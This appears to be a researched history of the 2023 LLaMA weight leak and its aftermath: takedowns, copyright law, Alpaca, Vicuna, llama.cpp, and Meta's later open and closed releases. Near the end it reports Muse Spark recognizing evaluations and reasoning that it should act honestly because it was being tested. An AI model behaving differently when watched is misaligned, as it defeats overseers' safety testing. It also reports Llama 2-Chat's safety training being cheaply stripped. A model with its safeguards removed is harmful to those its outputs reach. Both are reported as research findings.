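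By then, many people had made forks of llama-dl, their own copies of the repository on GitHub. OpSec's representative stated that, based on a "representative number" of forks, all or most of them infringed to the same extent as the original. When a network has more than 100 repositories and the sender makes this claim, GitHub can apply a notice to all of them at once. It therefore acted against 403 repositories, Presser's and 402 forks. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 20,517 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2024) gives the total for 2023, and this notice accounted for about 2% of it.

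GitHub did not need to decide whether Meta owned a copyright. OpSec swore under penalty of perjury only that it was authorized to act for the owner. It stated a "good faith belief" that there was infringement.

### What the notice removed and what it missed

The GitHub notice did not remove any weights from the internet, because Presser's repository held only a page of instructions and a download program. The weights were on Cloudflare. Some of the forks may not have worked, because anyone who copied the repository in its first hours got a program that pointed to Meta's disabled link. GitHub's action did make the weights somewhat harder to find, since it removed the simplest instructions for getting them and every copy in the fork network.

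In the notice, OpSec accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's material, which covered linking as well as storage. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says that facts, data and web addresses are generally not copyrightable. The address in the download program alone was therefore a weak basis for a complaint, and Meta's notice made sense only if the company owned a copyright in the files at that address.

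By 20 March, the weights were also circulating in forms unrelated to llama-dl. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023), a guide to running LLaMA at home, listed a torrent of weights converted for other software on 9 March and a new torrent of 4-bit weights two days later. The 4-bit version could run on graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory. GitHub did not control these torrents, and deleting a page that linked to one would not have stopped people from sharing the files.

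Copies survived even on sites that accept takedown notices. Neko-Institute-of-Science, the account that posted the OPT-175B weights on Hugging Face, also posted a converted LLaMA model there, *LLaMA-7B-HF*. The model's page linked to a torrent of all four sizes labelled 4 April 2023, two weeks after GitHub had acted. The page was still online in November 2024. Meta may not have known about it, or may no longer have cared by then.

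### Presser's counter-notice

A person whose material GitHub has removed can object by sending a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner starts legal action.

Presser sent a counter-notice, arguing that copyright did not protect the material. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, a news roundup from early 2024, GitHub restored the repository and Meta seemed to have taken no further legal action. The dispute appears to have ended without a lawsuit from either side, and shawwn's *llama-dl* was online again in November 2025.

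GitHub would have restored the repository after any valid counter-notice unless the owner responded with a lawsuit, so its decision to restore it is not evidence of who was right. Meta's decision not to sue is only slightly better evidence, because Meta would not have got the weights back even if it had won, and losing could have ended its claim to own the weights of all its other models.

### Whether copyright protects model weights

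Whether Meta has a copyright in the weights matters most for people who never applied for access. Approved applicants had accepted the license, so Meta could sue them for breach of contract. People who downloaded the torrent had not signed anything. Meta could argue that, under the license, using the software counted as acceptance, but someone who had never seen the terms could dispute that. A copyright would let Meta object to unauthorized copying even by people who had not agreed to the license.

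US copyright protects original works that a human author has recorded in some lasting form, but not facts, methods or systems. The argument that it covers weights starts with the choices Meta's engineers made. They selected the texts, decided how much of each to use and designed the network, and other choices would have produced different weights. The weights also determine what a computer does, much as a program does, and US law protects programs even though they are functional.

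But nobody at Meta chose any of LLaMA-65B's 65 billion weights. A training algorithm calculated them to reduce the model's prediction errors, so the engineers' decisions look more like the settings on a machine than like writing. Training the four models took about 1.77 million GPU hours, but that work doesn't help Meta either, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, that hard work without originality does not earn a copyright.

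Some opponents of protection also argue that nobody can own a model trained on publicly available text. This argument is weaker, because text that anyone can read online is often still under copyright, and people can own original works that draw on older material. Plagiarism Today noted that many people found it ironic that Meta used countless protected works without permission and then claimed copyright in the result. The training data included Books3, a collection of books that Presser had compiled.

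US law denies copyright protection to any part of a new work that uses existing material unlawfully. If a court found that the LLaMA weights contained material used unlawfully, Meta's claim to own them would be weaker.

Several courts have considered whether a model's weights infringe the copyright in its training data. The comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta over LLaMA. According to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*, they claimed that the model itself was a "derivative work", or adaptation, of their books. The judge dismissed that claim in November 2023 and in June 2025 ruled, on the evidence they had presented, that Meta's use of their books for training was fair use.

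In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. Both judgments concerned other people's rights in training material, and neither decided whether a developer owns a copyright in the weights.

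The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not, on its own, give people enough control over an AI system's output to make them its authors, although they may hold copyright in their creative selection, arrangement or changes. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court confirmed that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted.

Both dealt with the output of AI systems, such as pictures, but the reasoning is a problem for Meta. An engineer who chooses training data and settings influences the weights without determining any particular weight, much as a person writing a prompt influences a picture. Meta could reply that its engineers did far more than type a request, and that Thaler had named a machine as the only author. The case against protection still looks stronger under US law.

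The answer may differ elsewhere, though the European Union's separate right rewarding investment in databases is probably a poor fit too. The EU's highest court held in 2004 that the investment must go into collecting or checking existing data, not into creating new data. The money spent on training goes into creating the weights.

Meta had other possible claims. On the llama-dl page, Presser acknowledged that it might be illegal to knowingly use a private download link meant for someone else, but expected that Meta would not risk its reputation by pursuing people who did. Presser thought businesses were in more danger and warned that anyone who charged for access to LLaMA should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. Even that was uncertain, since Presser also cited Artbreeder, an image website that had used Nvidia's StyleGAN model despite a similar noncommercial license, apparently without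 any objection from Nvidia.

Meta was still sending legal notices about its models in 2026, including one emailed to the Heretic Free Software Project over its use of models derived from Llama. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reported that the project removed those models from every repository it controlled, so Meta got what it wanted without having to prove in court that it owned the weights.

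## What researchers did with the LLaMA weights

Within five weeks of LLaMA's release, university groups had turned it into two chatbots, and hobbyists had it running on laptops and a phone. Each chatbot cost at most $600 to make. Approved groups had found OPT-175B too expensive to fine-tune, but the smaller LLaMA models were cheap enough.

### Alpaca

Stanford University announced Alpaca on 13 March 2023, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, wanted a model that followed instructions and that academics could study closely. The best ones, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, were closed. LLaMA gave them a capable model to start from, but they also needed thousands of instructions with good answers, so they had OpenAI's model write them:

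1. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project called self-instruct.
2. They showed text-davinci-003 samples of these and asked for more. This produced 52,000 different examples for less than $500.
3. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples. It took three hours on eight 80 GB GPUs and cost less than $100.

The fine-tuning used 24 GPU hours, about 1/3,400 of the 82,432 that Meta had spent training LLaMA-7B.

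Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The test tasks came from the self-instruct project, like the 175 starting examples, and were mostly everyday ones such as writing emails. The result therefore suggests that Alpaca had learned to answer in the style of OpenAI's model, but not that it knew as much. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

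Stanford let the public try Alpaca on a website that filtered harmful output and added a hidden statistical watermark to the model's text. It later closed the site because of hosting costs and the filter's weaknesses.

### Vicuna

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, a group called LMSYS, came mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, and four other universities. They included Ying Sheng and Lianmin Zheng, who had worked on FlexGen, the program for running OPT-175B on one GPU.

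For *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS collected about 70,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and posted on the website ShareGPT, instead of generating examples. The group removed some unsuitable conversations, split up long ones and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on the rest. It scored the model's errors only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to write the replies and not the users' questions. Training took a day on eight GPUs. It cost about $300, partly because the group rented spare capacity that a cloud company could take back at any time.

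LMSYS tested Vicuna on 80 questions in eight categories. For each question, it gave GPT-4 the answers from Vicuna and one other chatbot and asked it to score each one out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, so LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having over 90% of ChatGPT's quality. It also called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

That caution was justified, because Vicuna's total depended on the chatbot GPT-4 compared it with. Vicuna scored 704 when paired with a 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, 10% more than when paired with ChatGPT. That difference is larger than the gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT, so the 90% figure means little. The ranking is more believable, since GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to both LLaMA and Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. But GPT-4 may have favored long, detailed answers, and LMSYS found it a poor judge of mathematics and code.

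Both chatbots relied on closed models as well as LLaMA. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, so Alpaca could not have become a commercial product even if Meta had allowed it.

### Making a model more truthful from the inside

Alpaca and Vicuna required fine-tuning, which some companies also offer through an API. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023) required reading and changing the model's activations, which an ordinary API does not allow. It examined whether LLaMA's activations distinguished true statements from false ones, even when the model gave false answers.

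They worked with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier words to the word it is processing. The method has four steps:

1. Run true and false answers to test questions through the model, and record the activations of every head.
2. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, on each head's activations to predict whether the answer was true.
3. For the heads whose probes work best, calculate the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.
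4. When the model answers a new question, add a multiple of that difference to those heads' activations before it produces each token.

For example, if one number in a head's activations averages 0.6 for true answers and 0.2 for false ones, the method raises that number without changing the weights.

The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, while LLaMA gave true answers to about 30% of the questions, according to the researchers' summary of *Inference-Time Intervention* on the Alignment Forum. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the probe only had to choose between true and false, where guessing would be right about half the time. The model had to write answers to questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Still, the probe did much better than chance, so the activations contained information about truth that the model's answers often did not reflect.

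Changing the activations raised Alpaca's score on the same benchmark, TruthfulQA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger changes made the answers more truthful but less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to comment. Li and colleagues therefore had to choose a strength that balanced the two.

Researchers could have tried this method on any model they could download, including the smaller OPT models, though LLaMA was more capable for its size. Approved researchers had access to everything the method required, so the study did not depend on the weights being public.

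LLaMA's descendants also became common in safety research. *Position* (2025), a paper urging AI companies to release small versions of their models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used these descendants to test attacks and safeguards or to study models' inner workings.

### Publishing a model without publishing LLaMA

A fine-tuned version of LLaMA contains Meta's work as well as the researchers' own, and Meta's license limited what researchers could do with it. Stanford published Alpaca's training data and method immediately but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. According to the Stanford group's download page, Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), the group uploaded the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's on 13 April, a month after the announcement.

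LMSYS did the same for Vicuna. It explained in LMSYS's *FastChat*, the project's GitHub page, that it was publishing delta weights "to comply with the LLaMA model license". A delta is what remains after subtracting each original weight from the matching fine-tuned weight:

delta = fine-tuned weight − original weight

Anyone with the original weights can add the delta back to get the fine-tuned model. The table shows this for a model with three weights.

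| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | −1.30 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.55 | −1.31 | 0.02 |
| Published delta | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Delta added to the original | 0.55 | −1.31 | 0.02 |
| Some unrelated model | −0.40 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Delta added to the unrelated model | −0.37 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Someone who has only the delta, in the third row, knows how much fine-tuning changed each weight but not the weight's original value. Adding the delta to an unrelated model does not help. The delta has one number for every weight, so it is as large as the full model at the same precision. Researchers released deltas so that they could share their own contribution while Meta still decided who got the original weights.

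Releasing a delta restricts access to the complete model only while Meta controls the original weights. Adding the delta to LLaMA gives the same result whether LLaMA came from Meta or from 4chan. Nobody checked who downloaded the delta, either. *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, a guide for a later project, gives a short command that fetches it from Hugging Face. After the leak, a person with the torrent could rebuild Vicuna as easily as an approved researcher could. They could then post the complete model for others to use without the original weights.

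Soon people could get LLaMA-7B without a torrent, because others had uploaded converted copies to Hugging Face. One uploader, in *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, offered to delete the copy if it broke any policies. Another, in *llama 7b*, asked people to use the files only if Meta had already approved their access and they had either lost their copy or had trouble converting it. This uploader accepted Meta's rules in principle but relied entirely on people's honesty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can recall every copy once weights are available for public download.

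Releasing deltas let Stanford and LMSYS avoid distributing LLaMA themselves, which protected them from a possible legal complaint. This may have been overcautious, since the OPT license, which Meta had largely reused for LLaMA, let researchers distribute derivative works. But it was unclear whether that covered posting a whole model for anyone to download, and the European Open Source AI Index still lists the copyright status of Alpaca's base model as unclear.

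Holding back Alpaca's weights did even less to prevent misuse. Anyone with LLaMA-7B could repeat the training for under $100, since Stanford had already paid for the examples and shared them. Taori and colleagues themselves argued that releasing the data, code and weights added little risk once they had described such a simple method.

### llama.cpp and LLaMA on a laptop

Meta's own program for running LLaMA required an Nvidia GPU, which most laptops lack. On 10 March, about a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, Bulgaria, published llama.cpp, an alternative that could run the model on a MacBook's CPU, with each weight stored in 4 bits. Gerganov warned in the instructions that the program was "hacked in an evening" and might not work correctly, as Willison (2026) recalled in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*.

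Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. According to *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, the machine was a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, which is not a typical laptop. But the two model files took up only about 4 GB and 8 GB, small enough for much cheaper machines.

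Others tried weaker hardware. By 12 March someone had the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token. The next day someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Both demonstrations were too slow for practical use, since a 100-token answer would take about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone.

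Volunteers soon improved llama.cpp. One of them, Justine Tunney (2023), described a change that let the program use the weights directly from the file instead of making a second copy in memory. The change halved the memory the program needed and made it load up to 100 times faster.

People with gaming cards could also follow cedrickchee's home guide, which started with 8-bit weights for beginners and then covered a harder setup with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit weights were made with GPTQ, a compression method that Frantar and colleagues had tested on OPT-175B. Research on Meta's first restricted model thus made its second, LLaMA, easier to run, including for people Meta had never approved.

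| Model | 4-bit weights made with GPTQ | Graphics memory needed | 4-bit file for llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 3.5 GB | 6 GB | 3.9 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.5 GB | 10 GB | Just under 8 GB |
| LLaMA-33B | 15.8 GB | 20 GB | 20 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 31.2 GB | 40 GB | 38 GB |

The llama.cpp files are somewhat larger because they also store a scale factor for each small group of weights. According to Tunney, a computer with 32 GB of ordinary memory could comfortably run the 33-billion-parameter model. The largest model needed either a workstation or two high-end gaming graphics cards.

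Willison (2023) noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that the Stanford researchers had probably tested the full 13.48 GB Alpaca model, not a 4 GB version. Their test therefore does not show how good a chatbot on a laptop would have been.

### What came from approved access and what came from the leak

The official and leaked files were the same, so published results don't show which copy researchers used. The only direct evidence is what they wrote about how they got the weights, and most wrote very little.

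| Work | What its authors disclosed | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Thanked Meta for releasing LLaMA and asked it about sharing the weights | Approved access, though they did not say so |
| Vicuna | Published a delta to comply with the license | Probably approved access, but unknown |
| Inference-time intervention | Nothing about how they got the weights | Unknown |
| llama.cpp | Some contributors had applied to Meta | A mixture |
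| cedrickchee's home guide | Linked to torrents for its readers | The leak, for most readers |

The evidence that a group got the weights through Meta's approval process is strongest for Alpaca. Its team asked Meta for guidance, and a group using a leaked copy would have had little reason to draw Meta's attention that way. Percy Liang, a member of the team, had led Stanford's evaluation of OPT-175B, and the team could easily have met the criteria Meta had published for that model. The Vicuna group had similar credentials. However, meeting the criteria does not prove that Meta approved either group before they started, and a researcher tired of waiting could have used the torrent.

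Downloading the weights from Meta's servers does not prove that someone was approved. Below the home guide, someone answering a question about torrents said they had downloaded LLaMA from Meta's Cloudfront, the service that delivered the files. That person may have been an approved applicant, or may have used Presser's program during the hours when it still relied on the leaker's signed link.

The llama.cpp project distributed code without weights. Tunney told new users to request access from Meta and referred to "many of us who signed up", so at least some contributors had filled out the form. Others might have struggled to get approval, since Tunney also credited anonymous people from 4chan with key work on the project. By early April, about 19,000 GitHub users had bookmarked llama.cpp. It seems unlikely that most of them had a licensed copy of the weights.

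*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared the GitHub activity of two groups to estimate LLaMA's effect on research as a whole. One was about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models, and the other was about 4,800 contributors to projects outside AI. The study covered 21 weeks around the release and excluded Meta's employees. Activity among the language model researchers fell in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out LLaMA, and then rose. The estimated increase was 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period. Work on public projects rose clearly among academics, but not among researchers in industry.

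Some of this increase would probably have happened without LLaMA, because interest in language models was growing quickly after ChatGPT and these researchers' activity was already rising before LLaMA came out. Habibi found a smaller increase when the analysis stopped just before OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, but that shorter period still includes the effect of ChatGPT. The study also had no data on who used LLaMA.

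The study also cannot separate the effects of approved access from those of the leak. Its main estimates omit the first seven days after the release, and the weights reached 4chan at the end of that week. Almost all the activity in the "after" period therefore took place when anyone could get LLaMA.

Alpaca, Vicuna and the study of truthfulness would probably have been possible without the leak, because all three came from the kind of researchers Meta meant to approve. The leak made the most difference to hobbyists and independent developers. They did much to make LLaMA easy to run, but they were the least likely to be approved through an application form that asked about institutions.

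The origin of the weights is even harder to trace in later papers. *RefLoRA* (2025), a study of more efficient fine-tuning, used LLaMA-7B from Hugging Face and noted that its license was noncommercial. Meta had distributed that model through signed links, so the researchers presumably used a copy uploaded by someone other than Meta. By 2025 this was an ordinary way to get a model for an academic experiment.

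### What became of this research

Most of these projects soon moved to newer models. LMSYS rebuilt Vicuna on Llama 2 in August 2023. It had also started Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. This was a more convincing test than asking GPT-4 to judge the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the site as a widely used benchmark.

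The truthfulness study's first author built the change in activations permanently into a Llama 2 model and posted the full model as *honest llama2 chat 7B*, with no need for a delta. Researchers still use related methods on models they can download. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* pushes the activations of Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses probes on Llama 3 and Google's Gemma models.

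In February 2026 the team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face, which had received one of Meta's first requests to remove LLaMA.

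## Meta's later releases: from Llama 2 to Muse Spark Open

Meta released its next language model, Llama 2, in July 2023, less than five months after announcing LLaMA. This time businesses could also use the model for free. By then Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had sent their letter about the leak.

### The senators' letter

Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, sent the letter on 6 June 2023 as leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), which published it. They did not object to open models in general. They wrote that having the full model allows research and testing that are harder with closed systems such as GPT-4, and that a larger community can find and fix more weaknesses. They also worried that concentrating AI in a few companies would stifle competition.

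The senators complained that Meta should have seen the leak coming. They wrote that the model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably", given how little Meta had done to protect it. This seems fair, because Stable Diffusion had leaked during a similar researcher-only release six months before LLaMA came out. The senators mentioned Stable Diffusion only for the deepfakes people made with it, although its leak would have supported their case better. They went too far in calling the distribution of LLaMA "unrestrained and permissive", since they had acknowledged two pages earlier that Meta offered it to approved researchers.

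Besides their questions about vetting and safeguards, the senators asked how Meta was tracking LLaMA's spread, including any use in scams against Facebook users, and whether it had changed its policies since the leak. They also asked whether Meta had rules for deciding when a model was too capable to make public, and whether it would publish an account of its risk testing like OpenAI's for GPT-4. Two of their nine questions were about Meta's use of its customers' data for training. The senators asked for answers by 15 June, nine days later.

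### Misuse of LLaMA, alleged and documented

Blumenthal and Hawley had little evidence that anyone had yet done harm with LLaMA, and they conceded that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen". Much of the misuse they described involved other models.

| Example in the letter | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son who needs money, while ChatGPT refused | LLaMA would help with a scam if asked, though not that anyone had used it for one |
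| People used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations | Real use that deceived other people, on a small scale |
| Stanford closed its public Alpaca demo after it gave false and troubling answers | A faulty chatbot, which is not the same as misuse |
| People made pornographic deepfakes with Stable Diffusion | Serious misuse of a different open model |
| People used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud | Misuse of a closed model |

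Even the Tinder example is a little weaker than the senators suggest, because the headline of the Vice article they cite describes people "trying" to use LLaMA this way. The senators also misstated a statistic, writing that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96% of the time. In the Fast Company headline they cite, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. That figure dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion was released.

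Stronger evidence came later. By the end of June 2023, the Washington Post had reported that an anonymous developer used LLaMA to build a sexual chatbot that would act out fantasies of rape and abuse. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta called this unauthorized because its terms forbade military use. Reuters could not establish how capable ChatBIT was. In 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was writing its articles with altered versions of Llama 3 run on its own machines.

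These cases confirm that people misused Meta's models, but only the chatbot can be traced to the first LLaMA with much confidence. The Russian operation, CopyCop, did not need the 2023 leak because it used a model that Meta had chosen to release widely. The Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT probably did not need it either, since Meta had released Llama 2, which also came in a 13-billion-parameter version, almost a year before the ChatBIT paper appeared.

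The record also contains little evidence about the flood of spam and phishing that some people predicted, because such text isn't labeled with the model that wrote it. OpenAI can search its records for accounts that run scams and publish what it finds, but Meta has no records of what people do with a downloaded copy. Public evidence of misuse will therefore tend to come from closed models even if criminals prefer open ones, so the shortage of documented LLaMA scams is only weak evidence that few took place.

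### What changed with Llama 2

Meta announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. The announcement does not mention the letter but covers some of the same subjects, including safety testing and forbidden uses. The table compares Llama 2's terms with LLaMA's.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, in billions of parameters | 7, 13, 33 and 65 | 7, 13 and 70, each with a chat version |
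| Intended users | Approved researchers | Researchers, developers and businesses |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed for companies with up to 700 million monthly users |
| Sharing copies | Unclear, under a personal license | Allowed if the license goes with them |
| Weights named in the license | No | Yes |
| Requests reported by Meta | Over 100,000 in 21 weeks | Over 150,000 in the first week |

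To download Llama 2, people still filled in a form on Meta's website, accepted the license and received a signed link by email. But they no longer had to be researchers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face also offered the model.

*Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (Al-Dahle, 2023) reported on 28 July that Meta had received 150,000 requests for the model in the first week. That is about 21,400 a day, 30 times the rate for LLaMA. Meta had approved about eight applicants a day for OPT-175B, and at that rate it would have needed 51 years to vet the first week's requests for Llama 2. The request form now served mainly to record who had accepted the terms.

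The registration step was also easy to avoid. The license let anyone who had Llama 2 pass it on, so people could legally post copies that others downloaded without contacting Meta. Researchers could also upload complete fine-tuned models and no longer had to publish deltas. In practice Llama 2 was an open-weight release with a registration step, even though the emailed link looked much like the one that had turned up in the LLaMA torrent.

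Meta still invited academics to apply to a new research community that would set a shared agenda for studying how to develop and release language models responsibly. Meta selected members from the applicants, but academics could get the weights without being selected.

### License limits and safety testing

Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 2's release had to ask Meta for a separate license. A startup that grew past the limit later did not need one. The clause therefore affected only a handful of the world's largest technology companies, most of which competed with Meta. A second clause prohibited licensees from using Llama 2's output to improve any other large language model.

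An acceptable use policy replaced LLaMA's short list of forbidden purposes with a longer one that included fraud, weapons and disinformation. Meta had no better way to detect violations than before. The policy gave it grounds to act against a business that openly broke the rules, but would have done little to deter a scammer.

Meta trained Llama 2's chat versions to refuse harmful requests. Its staff and outside firms attacked them with hostile prompts, a practice called red-teaming, and Meta used the results in further training. According to the Llama 2 paper, more than 350 people took part, and Meta held back a model with 34 billion parameters because it had not had time to red-team it properly. This process was more careful than any Meta had described for LLaMA.

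However, the red-teaming applied to the chat versions, and Meta also released the original models without that safety training. Anyone who wanted the letter from the fake son could use one of those instead. The training could also be removed from the chat versions. In October 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had done this to the largest one with a single GPU and less than $200, and that it then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Meta's safety work mattered most to businesses that wanted a well-behaved chatbot, and to their customers.

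### Why Meta opened Llama 2

Meta argued in its announcement that opening a model makes it safer, because thousands of developers can test it and fix problems quickly, and that it gives businesses access to tools they could not afford to build. It pointed to PyTorch, its free software for building AI, which had become an industry standard. It also said it had been "blown away" by the demand for LLaMA and by what researchers had built with it, but did not mention the leak.

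Outsiders have nonetheless offered the leak as an explanation, and LeCun's account of the internal debate gives this some support, since he said the pressure to open up Meta's models began then. But the leak did not force Meta to release Llama 2's weights. Llama 2 was a new model whose weights were still on Meta's computers, and Meta could have offered it through an API, as the senators had suggested. The leak probably served as a demonstration of what outside developers could do. Within weeks, volunteers had made LLaMA run on laptops at no cost to Meta, which made LeCun's argument about such developers much easier to believe.

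Demand is the explanation that Meta itself gave a number for. It explains the wider release well, but the commercial terms less well. Meta said the 100,000 requests for LLaMA came from researchers, and it could have satisfied them by approving people faster under the old license.

Competition explains the commercial terms better. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2023, after the leak but before Llama 2, that most companies training large language models had business models that led them to keep the technology closed. Meta did not sell cloud computing, and he expected it to benefit if the industry standardized on its tools and improved them. Meta would lose few sales by giving away a model, and OpenAI would find it harder to charge for a similar one. The two clauses that Meta kept also fit this explanation, because both were aimed at rivals. The timing fits too, because other groups had begun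 to release models that businesses could use freely, including Falcon, from Abu Dhabi, and OpenLLaMA, a reproduction of LLaMA trained from scratch on public data. If Meta had kept its noncommercial license, companies would increasingly have built on those models instead.

These explanations overlap, since the leak created some of the demand and Meta learned from the demand what it stood to gain. The commercial motive still seems the most important, because it alone explains both what Meta released and what it withheld.

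### Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta kept the same approach for almost two years. It released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, a version with 405 billion parameters that July, and Llama 4 in April 2025. People could get the models from Meta's website after submitting their details, or from other companies. Meta describes them on its developer site as broadly available under a permissive license with "certain restrictions".

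Those restrictions changed between versions. The Llama 3 terms required products to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3" and kept the limit of 700 million users and the ban on improving competing models, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Llama Community License Agreement*. Meta relaxed the ban with Llama 3.1, letting people train other models on Llama's output if they put "Llama" in the new model's name. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), as with LLaMA, people accepted the terms by clicking a button or by using the model.

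Llama 4's license gave people living in the European Union, and companies based mainly there, no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licenses, reproduces the clause. Both of the Llama 4 models that Meta released were multimodal, so a researcher in Paris had no license to run either, but could use a product that somebody elsewhere had built with one. In this respect, Llama 4 was less available to a European academic than LLaMA had been, at least on paper.

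Zuckerberg defended open release in an essay in July 2024. Part of his argument is directly relevant to the LLaMA leak, although the essay does not use it as an example. Some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not get them. Zuckerberg replied that spies could fairly easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were far from being able to stop them. He argued that closing the models would therefore disadvantage universities and small companies while doing little to hinder a hostile government. This was reasonable given the state of companies' security in 2024, but it would not apply to a company that learned to protect its weights. The argument also concerns only governments, and closing a model would still keep it from most scammers, who cannot carry out that kind of espionage.

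By July 2025 Zuckerberg sounded more cautious, writing in a short essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

### A closed model in April 2026

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, but did not make the weights available for download. The public could use the model on Meta's website and in its app. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered a private preview of an API to "select users". Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than those of Meta's rivals, which sold access to theirs. University researchers who wanted to study the inside of Meta's best model were now worse off than in 2022, when they could apply for the weights of OPT-175B.

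Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the decision a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. In a post quoted by Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models in future.

Meta tested Muse Spark for dangerous abilities and concluded that it was within safe margins "given its deployment context". Muse Spark's refusals to help with biological or chemical weapons depended partly on what Meta calls system-level guardrails, safeguards in the service around the model. A person running a downloaded copy could leave them out. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise found the risks acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant. Neither conclusion shows that the weights would have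 been safe to publish. In May Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reportedly called the model unsuitable for open release.

The tests also had a weakness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined, and that the model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected behavior in three of 20 evaluations, none of which involved dangerous abilities, and decided that it was no reason to delay the launch. That decision is easier to defend for a model on Meta's own computers, because Meta could change it or switch it off if it behaved worse in ordinary use than in testing. Meta could not do that with copies on other people's machines.

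Security may not have been the only reason. Wang later told Bloomberg that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for both security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta's commercial position had also changed. It had no API business to protect in 2023, but by October 2026 it had its own Model API, and any company that hosted Meta's weights could compete with it for customers. Meta did not connect the decision to the LLaMA leak of three years earlier in any of its explanations.

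### Muse Glimmer

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that could run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, in this case one from the Muse family. According to *Muse Glimmer* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, it was Meta's first open-weight release in 16 months. Artificial Analysis gave it 35 points on its general index, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two Llama 4 models, and 57 for the closed Muse Spark 1.2.

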